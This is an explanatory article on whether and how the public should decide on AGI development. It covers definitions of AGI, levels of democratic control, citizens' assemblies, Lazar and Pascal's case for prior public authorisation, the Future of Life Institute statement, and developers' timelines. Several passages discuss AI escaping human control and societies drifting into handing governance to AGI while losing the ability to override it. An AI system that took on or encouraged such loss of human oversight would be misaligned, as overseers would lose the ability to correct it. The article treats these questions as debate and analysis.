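# Public deliberation and democratic input into the direction of AGI development

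## What a public say over AGI could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a typical human. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build one, and several of their leaders say they are close. These companies mostly decide for themselves whether to continue, how fast, and for what purpose. Everyone else could influence those choices, or make them, through public deliberation and democratic input such as surveys, panels of citizens picked by lottery, referendums and legislation. Some philosophers and policy researchers want a public decision before anyone builds AGI. Others think the public is badly placed to make that decision, or that it is too early to ask. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "AGI" and "a say" each have several meanings.

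### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" is older than the companies developing it. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Since then people have applied it to many kinds of capable system.

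In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, a former White House adviser, define AGI as a non-biological computer system that can perform any cognitive function humans now perform, at the level of the median human or better. A system that outperformed professional mathematicians but could not follow a conversation among friends would not qualify. The required skill at each function is modest, though, since half of humanity exceeds the median.

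OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement from February 2023, defines AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without listing tasks or specifying which humans. The company's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates a system on how wide a range of tasks it covers and how well it performs them. A general system is "Emerging" if it matches or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" at the 99th. The percentiles cover only adults with the relevant skill, such as those literate and fluent in English for an English writing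 test. A model could therefore beat the median human at drafting contracts, which few people can do at all, and still fall short of the median lawyer. This comparison group makes the grid stricter than Lazar and Pascal's definition, but the grid is more forgiving on breadth because it requires only "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks those are and what share of them a system must pass.

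They also placed other people's definitions on the grid. Most match "Competent AGI", but the charter's test matches "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher. Two companies can therefore both promise AGI and mean quite different machines. Even within Google DeepMind, the standard has changed. Burnell and colleagues propose to test systems on ten mental faculties, from memory to social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That is a lower standard than comparing them with skilled adults.

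Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. On the Morris grid it is the top level, where a general system outperforms every human. Generality and ability are separate. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, by the science journalist Musser, illustrates this with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The public could in principle accept AGI and refuse superintelligence, but the two decisions may be hard to separate in practice because OpenAI regards the first AGI as one point on a continuum and expects progress to continue from there.

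These differences began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when the testers' software preserved its reasoning between steps, but the organisation behind the puzzles had already warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Researchers disagree too. Blaise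 Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first language models, while Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need.

This is a practical problem for anyone designing a public decision, because a law or ballot question that used the word "AGI" without defining it would leave the companies, or a court, to settle when it applied. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) go further and argue that picking a definition is itself a political act. The charter's test ranks paid work above other kinds, and the DeepMind grid leaves out physical tasks, which they see as a judgement about what is worth valuing. Their argument has force even for readers who don't accept their whole critique of intelligence testing, because whoever sets the threshold determines which systems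 a public decision covers.

### What there is to decide

The largest decision a public might make is whether to build AGI at all. It could refuse permanently, or until developers met some condition. It could also decide what AGI is for. For example, a country might want AI that speeds up medical research but not a general substitute for its workers. Finally, a public could choose pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models.

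The public could also have a say in the rules for whatever companies do build. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as what safety thresholds a model must meet before release, whether AI agents can be legal persons, and whether and how they may replace human workers. A narrower question is how a given model behaves, including what a chatbot will refuse to do and how hard it may try to persuade. Another is who gains, both in money and in access to the technology.

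What a public say over AGI means depends a good deal on who sets the agenda, the list of questions to be decided. OpenAI's statement called for a global conversation about how to govern AGI, distribute its benefits and share access. It did not include the question of whether to build AGI, and it says that stopping development forever is neither possible nor desirable. Lazar and Pascal want the public to answer that question first, and want no one to proceed unless the public says yes, which amounts to public authorisation.

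Giving the public a say over one of these decisions does not give it a say over the others. In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system to follow, then trained a research model on an edited version of them. If Anthropic had promised to adopt every principle, unedited, in every product, the public would have governed how Claude talks, but it would still have had no part in deciding whether Anthropic trained a more powerful successor, when, or with what safeguards.

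Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for sharing power over an AI company's decisions when a decision harms or benefits outsiders, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. A chatbot's default tone hardly qualifies, because users can change it in the settings. Building a machine that could do most people's jobs seems to meet all three conditions, though Ovadya and colleagues leave open which decisions the public should make.

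### From input to control

Democratic input means that a body gathers the public's views but remains free to ignore them, whereas democratic control gives the public the power to set the agenda and make decisions that bind developers. Lazar and Pascal insist on this distinction because whoever accepts input has already decided where it is welcome. They add that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that money will end up determining its agenda, whatever its corporate structure.

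The Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues ranks several arrangements between the two. They based it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. In their framework, control passes from an organisation, such as a company or a regulator, to a democratic process.

| Level | What passes to the public | What the organisation keeps |
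|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Every decision |
| L1 | A chance to inform the decision through recommendations | The choice of question and occasion, and freedom to interpret or ignore the answer |
| L2 | The drafting of a complete decision, which takes effect by default | A power to amend or veto, by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The final decision, which the organisation cannot veto if it is feasible | The choice of when to ask, and about what |
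| L4 | A guaranteed occasion: a set event, such as plans to deploy a new model, triggers a binding process | The design of the process and of the trigger |
| L5 | Authority over the process itself, including when and how the public decides | Whatever lies outside the agreed domain |

L1 is simply input, and Ovadya and colleagues place the Anthropic exercise roughly there. It is less obvious where control begins. At L3 a company can no longer overturn the public's answer, but it still chooses the question, so the public has only half of what Lazar and Pascal's test requires. The public gains control of the agenda only at L5, and only within one domain. One organisation can also sit at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a developer that sets the rules for its model's behaviour at L4 and makes its release decisions at L2. A company that says it has "democratised"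 its AI therefore tells people little unless it specifies both the level and the decision.

A high level does not guarantee a good process either. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on the company's platforms, which puts it at L4, but Meta did not design it to represent anyone. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only inform the company, which puts them at L1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask separately whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the organisation can legally bind itself, and whether outsiders accept the result. Outsiders' acceptance bears on legitimacy, the right of a body to make decisions that bind others, which is distinct from the quality of those decisions. A company's engineers might choose better safety rules than a panel of citizens would and still lack the right to choose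 for everyone.

### How publics decide

An ordinary opinion poll is the cheapest way to find out what people want. A polling firm questions perhaps one or two thousand people, giving them no information beyond what is in the questions, and reports percentages that bind nobody. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the answers as surface impressions of headlines and attributes this to "rational ignorance", meaning that one person's opinion has so little effect that few people have reason to study an issue or face its trade-offs. That is a serious weakness on a subject as unfamiliar as AGI. Still, a poll reaches people who would never give up a weekend to discuss AI, and anyone can repeat it every month.

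The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to address public ignorance of policy issues. Organisers first poll a random sample, then invite its members to spend a weekend together. The participants receive balanced briefing papers, discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and put the questions they develop to competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original survey again. When South Koreans deliberated on unification in 2011, the share who thought their country should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Stanford presents such shifts as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed. That is an inference about people who did not take part and whose views have not changed, so a government that follows the second survey may be acting on opinions most of its voters do not hold.

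A citizens' assembly requires more work from its members and produces more detailed input. The members are chosen by lottery to resemble the population. They learn about an issue, deliberate (weigh reasons and evidence together before forming a judgement) and make recommendations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, studied 289 deliberative processes for *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) and counted only six full-scale assemblies up to October 2019, in Canada and Ireland. On average, they had 90 members who met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, while the average deliberative poll involved 226 people for 1.6 days.

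Organisers often select members in two stages. They post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations at random, then draw again among those who accept so that the final group matches the population on traits such as age and sex. The second draw corrects for the traits organisers measure, but cannot fully correct for a greater interest in politics among people who accept. Members hear experts, interest groups and affected people, and can usually call further witnesses. They then discuss the options with trained facilitators and vote on a report, often with a minority report attached. The authority that commissioned the assembly usually sets the question, and normally owes the assembly only a public response. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, however, a standing council of 24 citizens, also chosen by lot, picks topics for further panels.

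Every eligible voter can take part in a referendum. Voters inform themselves or rely on the campaigns and the press, though in parts of the United States a panel of about two dozen citizens first studies a ballot measure for several days and writes a statement of key facts for other voters. Voters usually answer yes or no to a text that somebody else has drafted. The legal force of the result depends on the country's constitution. An Irish referendum can amend the constitution directly, whereas the British referendum of 2016 on leaving the European Union was legally advisory.

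Legislators are elected, learn about issues from committee hearings, staff, officials and lobbyists, and answer to voters at the next election. A legislature sets its own agenda and passes statutes and budgets. Unlike the results of a poll or a citizens' assembly, its laws bind every company in its jurisdiction, including those that never agreed to take part.

Governments can also combine these forms. From 2016 to 2018, an assembly of about a hundred Irish citizens studied abortion and other subjects. Their recommendations went to parliament, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban on abortion. British Columbia's 2004 assembly proposed a new electoral system, which also went to a referendum but fell short of the 60% it needed.

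## The case that the public should first decide whether to build AGI

Lazar and Pascal want no one to build AGI without the public's approval. They wrote *AGI and Democracy* in early 2024. The cover says March 2023, but they write about 2023 as a past year, and they had published an earlier version, *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, on 13 February 2024. They thought the best models of the time were far from AGI, but considered the question of whether to build it urgent because developers expected to do so within two to five years.

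The argument has four premises. First, AGI would change everyone's life and disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. Second, it will arrive only if people choose to build it. Third, a few people at a few companies are now making that choice. Fourth, in a democracy the people are sovereign, so a choice this large belongs to all of them as equals, at least through their representatives. If all four are true, a company that pursues AGI on its own authority is making a decision that belongs to the public.

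The claim about AGI's effects is a forecast, and Lazar and Pascal offer little evidence for it beyond what follows from their definition. A machine that matched the median person at every cognitive task could do many jobs if it were cheap enough to run. But large effects on people who cannot avoid them would be enough for the argument, even if some earlier inventions had larger ones.

A single company that stopped building AGI might only hand the lead to a rival, so the choice of whether to build it is real mainly for governments, or for companies acting together. Lazar and Pascal point to human cloning as a technology that societies held back. People who doubt that AGI is coming at all also agree that building it is a choice. A Noema essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* describes inevitability as "manufactured" by decisions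 about funding and attention. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, also refuses to accept that AI adoption is inevitable, and wants workers to help decide when and how companies develop AI.

Few people are deciding whether to build AGI. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 campaign fronted by popular YouTubers, describes "a handful of companies" racing with no oversight. Investors and chip suppliers also have influence, and a legislature could forbid the work, but the companies decide because nobody with the power to overrule them has done so.

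The claim that such momentous choices belong to everyone is the hardest to defend, because liberal democracies leave many of them in private hands. The public didn't vote on the World Wide Web, and people can found new religions without majority approval. Lazar and Pascal call it "self-evidently undemocratic" to let companies pursue AGI unilaterally, but that is self-evident only to someone who already accepts a principle that distinguishes AGI from the web.

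### Why guardrails are not enough

Most public debate about AI concerns guardrails, which are rules that limit a technology's harm while developers continue to build it. Lazar and Pascal support guardrails but think the public should first decide whether to build AGI at all. A rule that a company must test a model before release presupposes that the company will build the model, so people who can comment only on such rules have no say in whether it is built.

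Lazar and Pascal also doubt that the companies can act for the public. A board of directors, however well-meaning, cannot represent all the societies that AGI would change. Developers face many choices on the way to AGI, such as where to get training data and how to filter it, and Lazar and Pascal expect many of these choices to pit the public interest against investors' returns. Their example is the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. The example is imperfect, because the board was under pressure not only from investors but also from staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. Even if the public approved AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a publicly funded developer working alongside the private ones.

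A strict guardrail can have the same effect as a decision not to build AGI. *Statement* (Aguirre, September 2026) called for governments to license AI systems before companies develop them, and to require a guarantee that the systems are controllable. If no company could give that guarantee, the licence rule would stop AGI without anyone having voted on it. Under Lazar and Pascal's proposal, by contrast, even a developer that met every rule would have to wait for a "democratic greenlight".

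### Who has a right to decide

Three principles from political philosophy could explain why AGI belongs to the public when the web did not. Each implies a different public.

One argument is that people affected by a decision should share in making it. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) trace this idea to the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas and apply it to AI systems that already influence who gets a loan or a university place. They conclude that people have a right to help set AI's objectives and decide which risks are acceptable, not only to complain about its errors.

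AGI would affect everyone alive and probably everyone born later. Billions of the living are children or citizens of states without free elections, and future people cannot vote. The principle that everyone affected should have a say also doesn't specify how to weigh people who are affected to different degrees. A translator may lose her living to AGI while a pensioner notices only a better telephone service, and it is unclear whether they should have equal votes. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle is also circular. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, so organisers can't draw up the electorate before the vote unless they include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect.

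A second principle is that nobody should live at another's discretion. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, call this domination, and their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave is unfree even if the master never uses the whip, because the master could. On this view, an AI company with excellent motives still wrongs people if it can remake their working lives and they cannot stop it. In a 2016 remark quoted in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Altman said that if he were an outsider he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" For that reason he spoke of letting people elect representatives to a governance board, but OpenAI never held the election.

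Preventing domination requires a check on power, but not necessarily a worldwide vote. Congress could pass a law ending American companies' discretion over Americans, using the electorate and institutions that already exist. The law would do much less for a Kenyan, who would depend on the goodwill of American voters instead of American executives. A government that took over AGI development could dominate its own citizens more thoroughly than a company can, so the case against domination also supports limits on public power.

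The third principle is that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their consent. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* illustrates it with a tenant who experiments with explosive chemicals in a block of flats. The neighbours would call the police, and the tenant's admission that the building might blow up would not reassure them. Leaders of several AI companies have similarly said publicly that their technology might kill everyone.

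Taken literally, however, this principle gives every person on Earth a veto. Consent belongs to individuals, so if the tenants voted thirty to twenty-nine to let the experiments continue, the twenty-nine would still not have consented. A universal veto would also forbid aviation and most driving, which endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The usual solution is to let a fair collective procedure consent on everyone's behalf. That is sensible, but it turns consent into majority rule and leaves open which majority counts.

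All three principles suggest that humanity as a whole should decide, not just the users of AI products, whom companies can most easily consult. Someone could lose her job to AGI without ever having used a chatbot. But humanity has no institution that could make the decision. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that a company's rules for its models lack authority because no identifiable political community wrote them. A worldwide vote would face a similar difficulty, since there is no worldwide political community to hold it. Team Human accepts signatures from almost every country, but its organisers deliver them to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

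The United Nations is the closest thing to a common forum. Aguirre reports that in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. That same week, President Trump, whose country is home to most of the leading developers, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Only national electorates could therefore make a binding decision soon, above all those in the countries where the developers work. Lazar and Pascal seem to accept this, since they write of "democratic publics" in the plural and allow people to govern through representatives. An American vote would be unfair to most of the people AGI would affect, but it would include far more of them than a company board does. The lack of a perfect electorate is therefore a poor reason to leave the decision with company boards, though it is a good reason to distrust any single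 country that claims to have authorised AGI for the world. A national refusal raises fewer of these problems because it imposes no new danger on foreigners, although it might deny them benefits they wanted.

### Why safe AGI might still end self-government

Many opponents of AGI fear that it would escape human control and kill people. Lazar and Pascal make a second argument, which would apply even if engineers removed that danger. A system better than most people at all cognitive tasks would very likely be better at governing, because designing, carrying out and enforcing rules are cognitive tasks. Clubs, schools and workplaces would be tempted to let it run their affairs, and so would the agencies responsible for health care, policing and elections.

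At first people would still choose the goals. But once they found that the system did tasks better than they could, they might ask it which tasks to take on, and later let it set their priorities. If new problems arose faster than people could think about them, they might give it blanket authority to decide and act. Nobody would have seized power, and the machine would have done only what people asked. Lazar and Pascal compare the process to an absent-minded walk down a primrose path.

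Lazar and Pascal don't think an off switch would prevent this. Decades of research on automation have found that people who hand a task to a machine and then supervise it are bad at stepping in when it matters. They link to a classic 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves operators with the hardest interventions while depriving them of practice. A society could similarly keep every formal power to overrule its AGI but lose the ability to use it. Having some AGIs supervise others would not help either, because people would still not be in control.

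Lazar and Pascal define AGI by the median human, but a system only as good as the median human at drafting laws would be no threat to a competent civil service. The temptation they describe requires a system that beats the people who now govern, a much higher standard. Their definition does say "or better", and developers mean to go beyond the median, so this affects the timing more than the conclusion.

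It is also unclear whether delegation ends self-government. Voters already leave interest rates to central bankers and trials to judges, and they remain self-governing as long as they can take those powers back. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles backed by an unusually mixed American coalition, leaves people to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Lazar and Pascal fear that people would become unable to reverse the delegation, through lost skill and habit rather than law. Nobody can test that prediction before AGI exists, but Lazar and Pascal note that people already defer easily to computer systems with serious flaws.

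*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory written after its author discussed AGI with Altman, raises the same worry but proposes a different remedy. It argues that developers should train guardrails into a model, but that the model's good character is "never a substitute for our democratic process". It credits checks and balances for the United States lasting 250 years in spite of some of its presidents. The essay therefore calls for people to build and deploy AI in ways that spread its power widely from the start. This would be a reason to build AGI differently, whereas Lazar and Pascal doubt that democracies should build it at all.

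The order of events matters most here for Lazar and Pascal's wider case. If AGI would weaken people's capacity to govern themselves, a vote held after it arrives might come too late to be free, which supports asking the public first. This doesn't settle how people should vote, and some might prefer efficient rule by machines. Lazar and Pascal reject that future but want the public to debate it.

### Safety and consent as separate conditions

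On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against dangers from advanced AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

More than 700 people had signed by the day of its release, according to RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands have signed since. Their demand differs somewhat from Lazar and Pascal's, because the proposed ban would still let a company build a machine that matched the median human, so long as the machine fell well short of outperforming everyone.

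*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeated both conditions in March 2026. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, describes how faith groups, trade unions, conservative broadcasters and progressive campaigners wrote its 33 principles at a series of workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. One principle requires democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree", for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life. This is closer to Lazar and Pascal's position than the original Statement was. The principle would cover AGI, and as worded, it would not let a presidential order alone approve AGI. The coalition is broad but self-selected, so its agreement is no substitute for the public support it asks for.

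Requiring public consent as well as safety makes a difference only when scientists agree that a system is safe and the public still doesn't want it. The public could reasonably object, because several of the harms mentioned in the Statement's introduction, including economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, could come from a superintelligence that worked exactly as its owner intended. For example, a perfectly controllable machine could put most people out of work. Engineers' ability to judge whether a machine is controllable gives them no special authority on whether people should want to live with it.

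Deciding whether a superintelligence is safe also involves a judgement that science can't make. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed the Statement although he doubts anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Researchers might one day agree that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people hope to gain and how much they mind the danger, and researchers have no more right than anyone else to decide that for other people.

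Abiri adds a practical reason. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the right objectives and behave safely, but this doesn't settle what right the company had to choose those objectives. He argues that social media companies gave people far more opportunity to publish and organise, yet still faced a crisis of trust because the public questioned why a few firms should rule online speech. He expects AI companies to meet similar resistance if they rely on performance alone. His evidence is about what people will accept, not what a company has a right to do, and a badly informed public might accept a great deal. Still, it suggests that developers who proceed without public consent may face years of conflict even if their product is safe.

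Supporters of the Statement differ in how much weight they give to public consent. In the institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the Statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures and doesn't mention the public. Bengio wants people to have "a much stronger say". Anthony Aguirre, who now runs the institute, comes closest to Lazar and Pascal when he complains that nobody developing these systems has been asking humanity "if this is OK".

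"Public buy-in" is also vague. The Statement doesn't specify which public it means, how large a majority would be strong enough, or who would declare the condition met. It doesn't require a vote, so a favourable opinion poll might count, and companies can influence public opinion. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who remembers colleagues saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let them build it. Support won by advertising would satisfy the Statement's wording without giving the public a say in whether to build AGI.

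The policy analyst Dean Ball objected on related grounds. He said that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign, and that he couldn't see how existing research would continue under a ban lasting until someone proved superintelligence safe. He also feared the powerful global body that enforcement might require. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition but a weaker defence of the buy-in condition, because legislators had to define those terms when they banned child labour, and the condition doesn't define how the public would decide. Until someone defines this, whoever gets to announce that the public has been won over can lift the ban.

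### Whether people have already agreed

Defenders of the companies sometimes say that the public has consented by using the products. ChatGPT gained around 100 million users within about two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to use it. This is decent evidence that people like having a chatbot, and subscribers do help pay for the next model.

People's use of current AI products is weak evidence that they consent to AGI. Meg Leta Jones, a professor quoted in Dazed's *Are we in a tech consent crisis?*, says consent must be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable". Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a covering letter has agreed to help with the letter, not to the creation of a machine that could do the job she is applying for. Few users know what the company plans to build next. Many use AI because an employer expects it or because they fear falling behind colleagues who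 do. Cancelling a subscription wouldn't undo AGI's effect on a user's profession. Users also have no authority to consent on behalf of everyone else.

The other objection is that inventors have never needed the public's permission. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's two conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The historical claim is mostly right. The public never authorised the printing press, and requiring strong public support first might have delayed its use for a long time.

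Societies do require licences for some dangerous activities, though, such as selling a new medicine or running a nuclear reactor. These examples support the demand for safety better than the demand for consent, because a drug regulator assesses whether a medicine works and what harm it does, not whether the public wants it to exist. Human cloning is closer to what Lazar and Pascal have in mind, since many people opposed it on moral grounds as well as for its dangers.

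A stronger version of the objection is that democracies have already decided. In a free society people may do what the law does not forbid, and elected governments know what the AI companies are trying to build. The Trump administration has been open about its position. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, dismissed talk of existential risk shortly before the Statement appeared, and that the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". If representatives may decide for the public, as Lazar and Pascal allow, perhaps they have already done so.

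Lazar and Pascal would answer that this is a choice made "passively, by default", and that the people have to "call the question". A legislature that debated AGI and voted to permit it would presumably satisfy them, even if they disliked the result, but one that never voted would not. Most inventions don't need a vote beforehand, because a government can watch what happens and pass laws afterwards. Lazar and Pascal want an exception for AGI, and whether it should get one depends on how much it would change and how easily people could undo the change. If AGI turned out to resemble earlier kinds of software, regulators could deal with its harms as they appeared, and there would be little reason to make developers wait for a vote.

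## What developers' stated goals and short timelines add

Lazar and Pascal also think the public has little time to decide. They warn that people who don't shape the companies' agenda now "may miss the chance to do so at all".

Several companies say they aim to build AGI. They expect to succeed within a few years and have the money, computers and staff to make a serious attempt. Public institutions often need several years to make a major decision and write it into law, so if the public waits until AGI is obviously close, the companies may finish before it has decided anything. This argument assumes that a decision made after AGI arrives would be worth much less than one made before. One reason to think so is Lazar and Pascal's fear that people would drift into letting AGI govern them. Another is that nobody can uninvent AGI once several companies know how to build it.

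### What developers have announced

OpenAI gave no date for AGI in its 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and acknowledged that progress "could hit a wall". But it described a successful transition to a world with superintelligence as perhaps the most important project in human history, and it wanted "public consultation for major decisions".

About a year later, Lazar and Pascal reported that developers estimated AGI was two to five years away. They also wrote that five of the world's seven most valuable companies had an explicit mission to achieve it.

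Company leaders gave more specific dates in 2025. TIME reported that in January Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" and was turning its attention to superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects other forecasts. Altman told Bloomberg that developers would probably build AGI during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

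Anthropic also made an official forecast, telling the White House science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, a far higher standard than the median human. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025 at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, proposes judging the forecast wrong if AI obviously can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by the start of July 2027.

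Amodei now seems to expect powerful AI slightly later. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that it was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two, which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The scaling laws are the observed tendency of AI to improve steadily as developers use more computing power. The essay is mainly about how legislatures are too slow for this pace. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In the several years that Congress can take to act, he writes, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

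Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has instead moved his AGI forecast earlier. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), he said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, and in October two to three. Between June and October, the latest date he considered likely therefore moved from mid-2031 to late 2029.

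Lazar and Pascal published the first version of their essay in February 2024, so the window of two to five years runs from February 2026 to February 2029. As of December 2026, ten months of it have passed and a little over two years remain. Greg Brockman's "AGI era" began within the window, if one accepts his loose use of the term. AGI by Hassabis's stricter definition would arrive between October 2028 and October 2029, in the last few months of the window or just after it.

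### What remains if the dates are wrong

Even if AGI were thirty years away, people could still ask who gave companies the authority to try to build a machine that the companies expect to transform everyone's life. If a firm announced plans to dam a river and flood a valley, the residents could ask who had given it permission, even if they thought its completion date was far too optimistic. OpenAI's own principles support asking this question, since the company wrote in 2023 that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity".

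A developer's intent to build AGI matters much less without the means to act on it. Parliament doesn't need to respond to a hobbyist who announces that he is building AGI. But OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That is enough to fund a serious attempt, though it doesn't guarantee success. The companies' funding also depends partly on the forecasts, since investors who stopped believing in AGI might put their money elsewhere.

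Public institutions are slow whether or not the forecasts are right, but their slowness is easy to exaggerate. Ireland took about two years to get from its citizens' assembly to the 2018 abortion referendum, and many parliaments passed emergency laws within weeks of the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Legislatures act quickly when they can see a danger and broadly agree on what to do. Neither condition holds for AGI yet, though Amodei thinks recent evidence of AI's ability to break into computer systems has made policymakers much more willing to act.

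Developers' forecasts affect how urgent a decision on AGI is, but have little bearing on who should make it. If the forecasts are badly wrong and AGI is thirty years away, a parliament could reasonably deal with housing and hospitals first, but the question of who should decide would remain. Lazar and Pascal use the forecasts only to argue for urgency when they write that people should ask now whether AGI is compatible with democracy, even if they regard the companies' mission as "just hype".

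### A worked example of starting now or waiting

In an example with invented figures, a public process takes three years from its first meeting to a law in force, and there is a 10% chance of AGI within three years. If AGI arrives within those three years, even a process that starts today will finish too late, so the 10% does not measure the risk of waiting. Starting today helps if AGI arrives later, because a process that began after a delay might not finish in time.

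Waiting three years to begin would mean that the law takes effect at the end of year six. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in years four to six, given that it hasn't arrived by the end of year three, the overall chance that it arrives in those years is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. In those cases, only an early start gives the public its say in time. Let L be the loss to the public, measured in money for convenience, when AGI arrives before the public has decided. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.09 × L.

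If the process costs $50 million, the worst case is that people learn so much about AI over the next three years that everything has to be redone and the whole sum is wasted. Starting now is still worthwhile if 0.09 × L is more than $50 million, which means that L must exceed about $556 million (less than two dollars per American).

The same calculation gives quite different results for other probabilities.

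| Chance of AGI within three years | Chance that an early start is in time and a late start is not | Loss (L) above which starting now is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $5.1 billion |
| 10% | 9% | $556 million |
| 50% | 25% | $200 million |
| 90% | 9% | $556 million |

The benefit of starting now is greatest when the chance of AGI within three years is 50%. The benefit is no greater at 90% than at 10%, because AGI would usually arrive before even a process started now had finished. Someone who believes the shortest forecasts should therefore want a much faster process, or a temporary law that holds developers back while the public deliberates.

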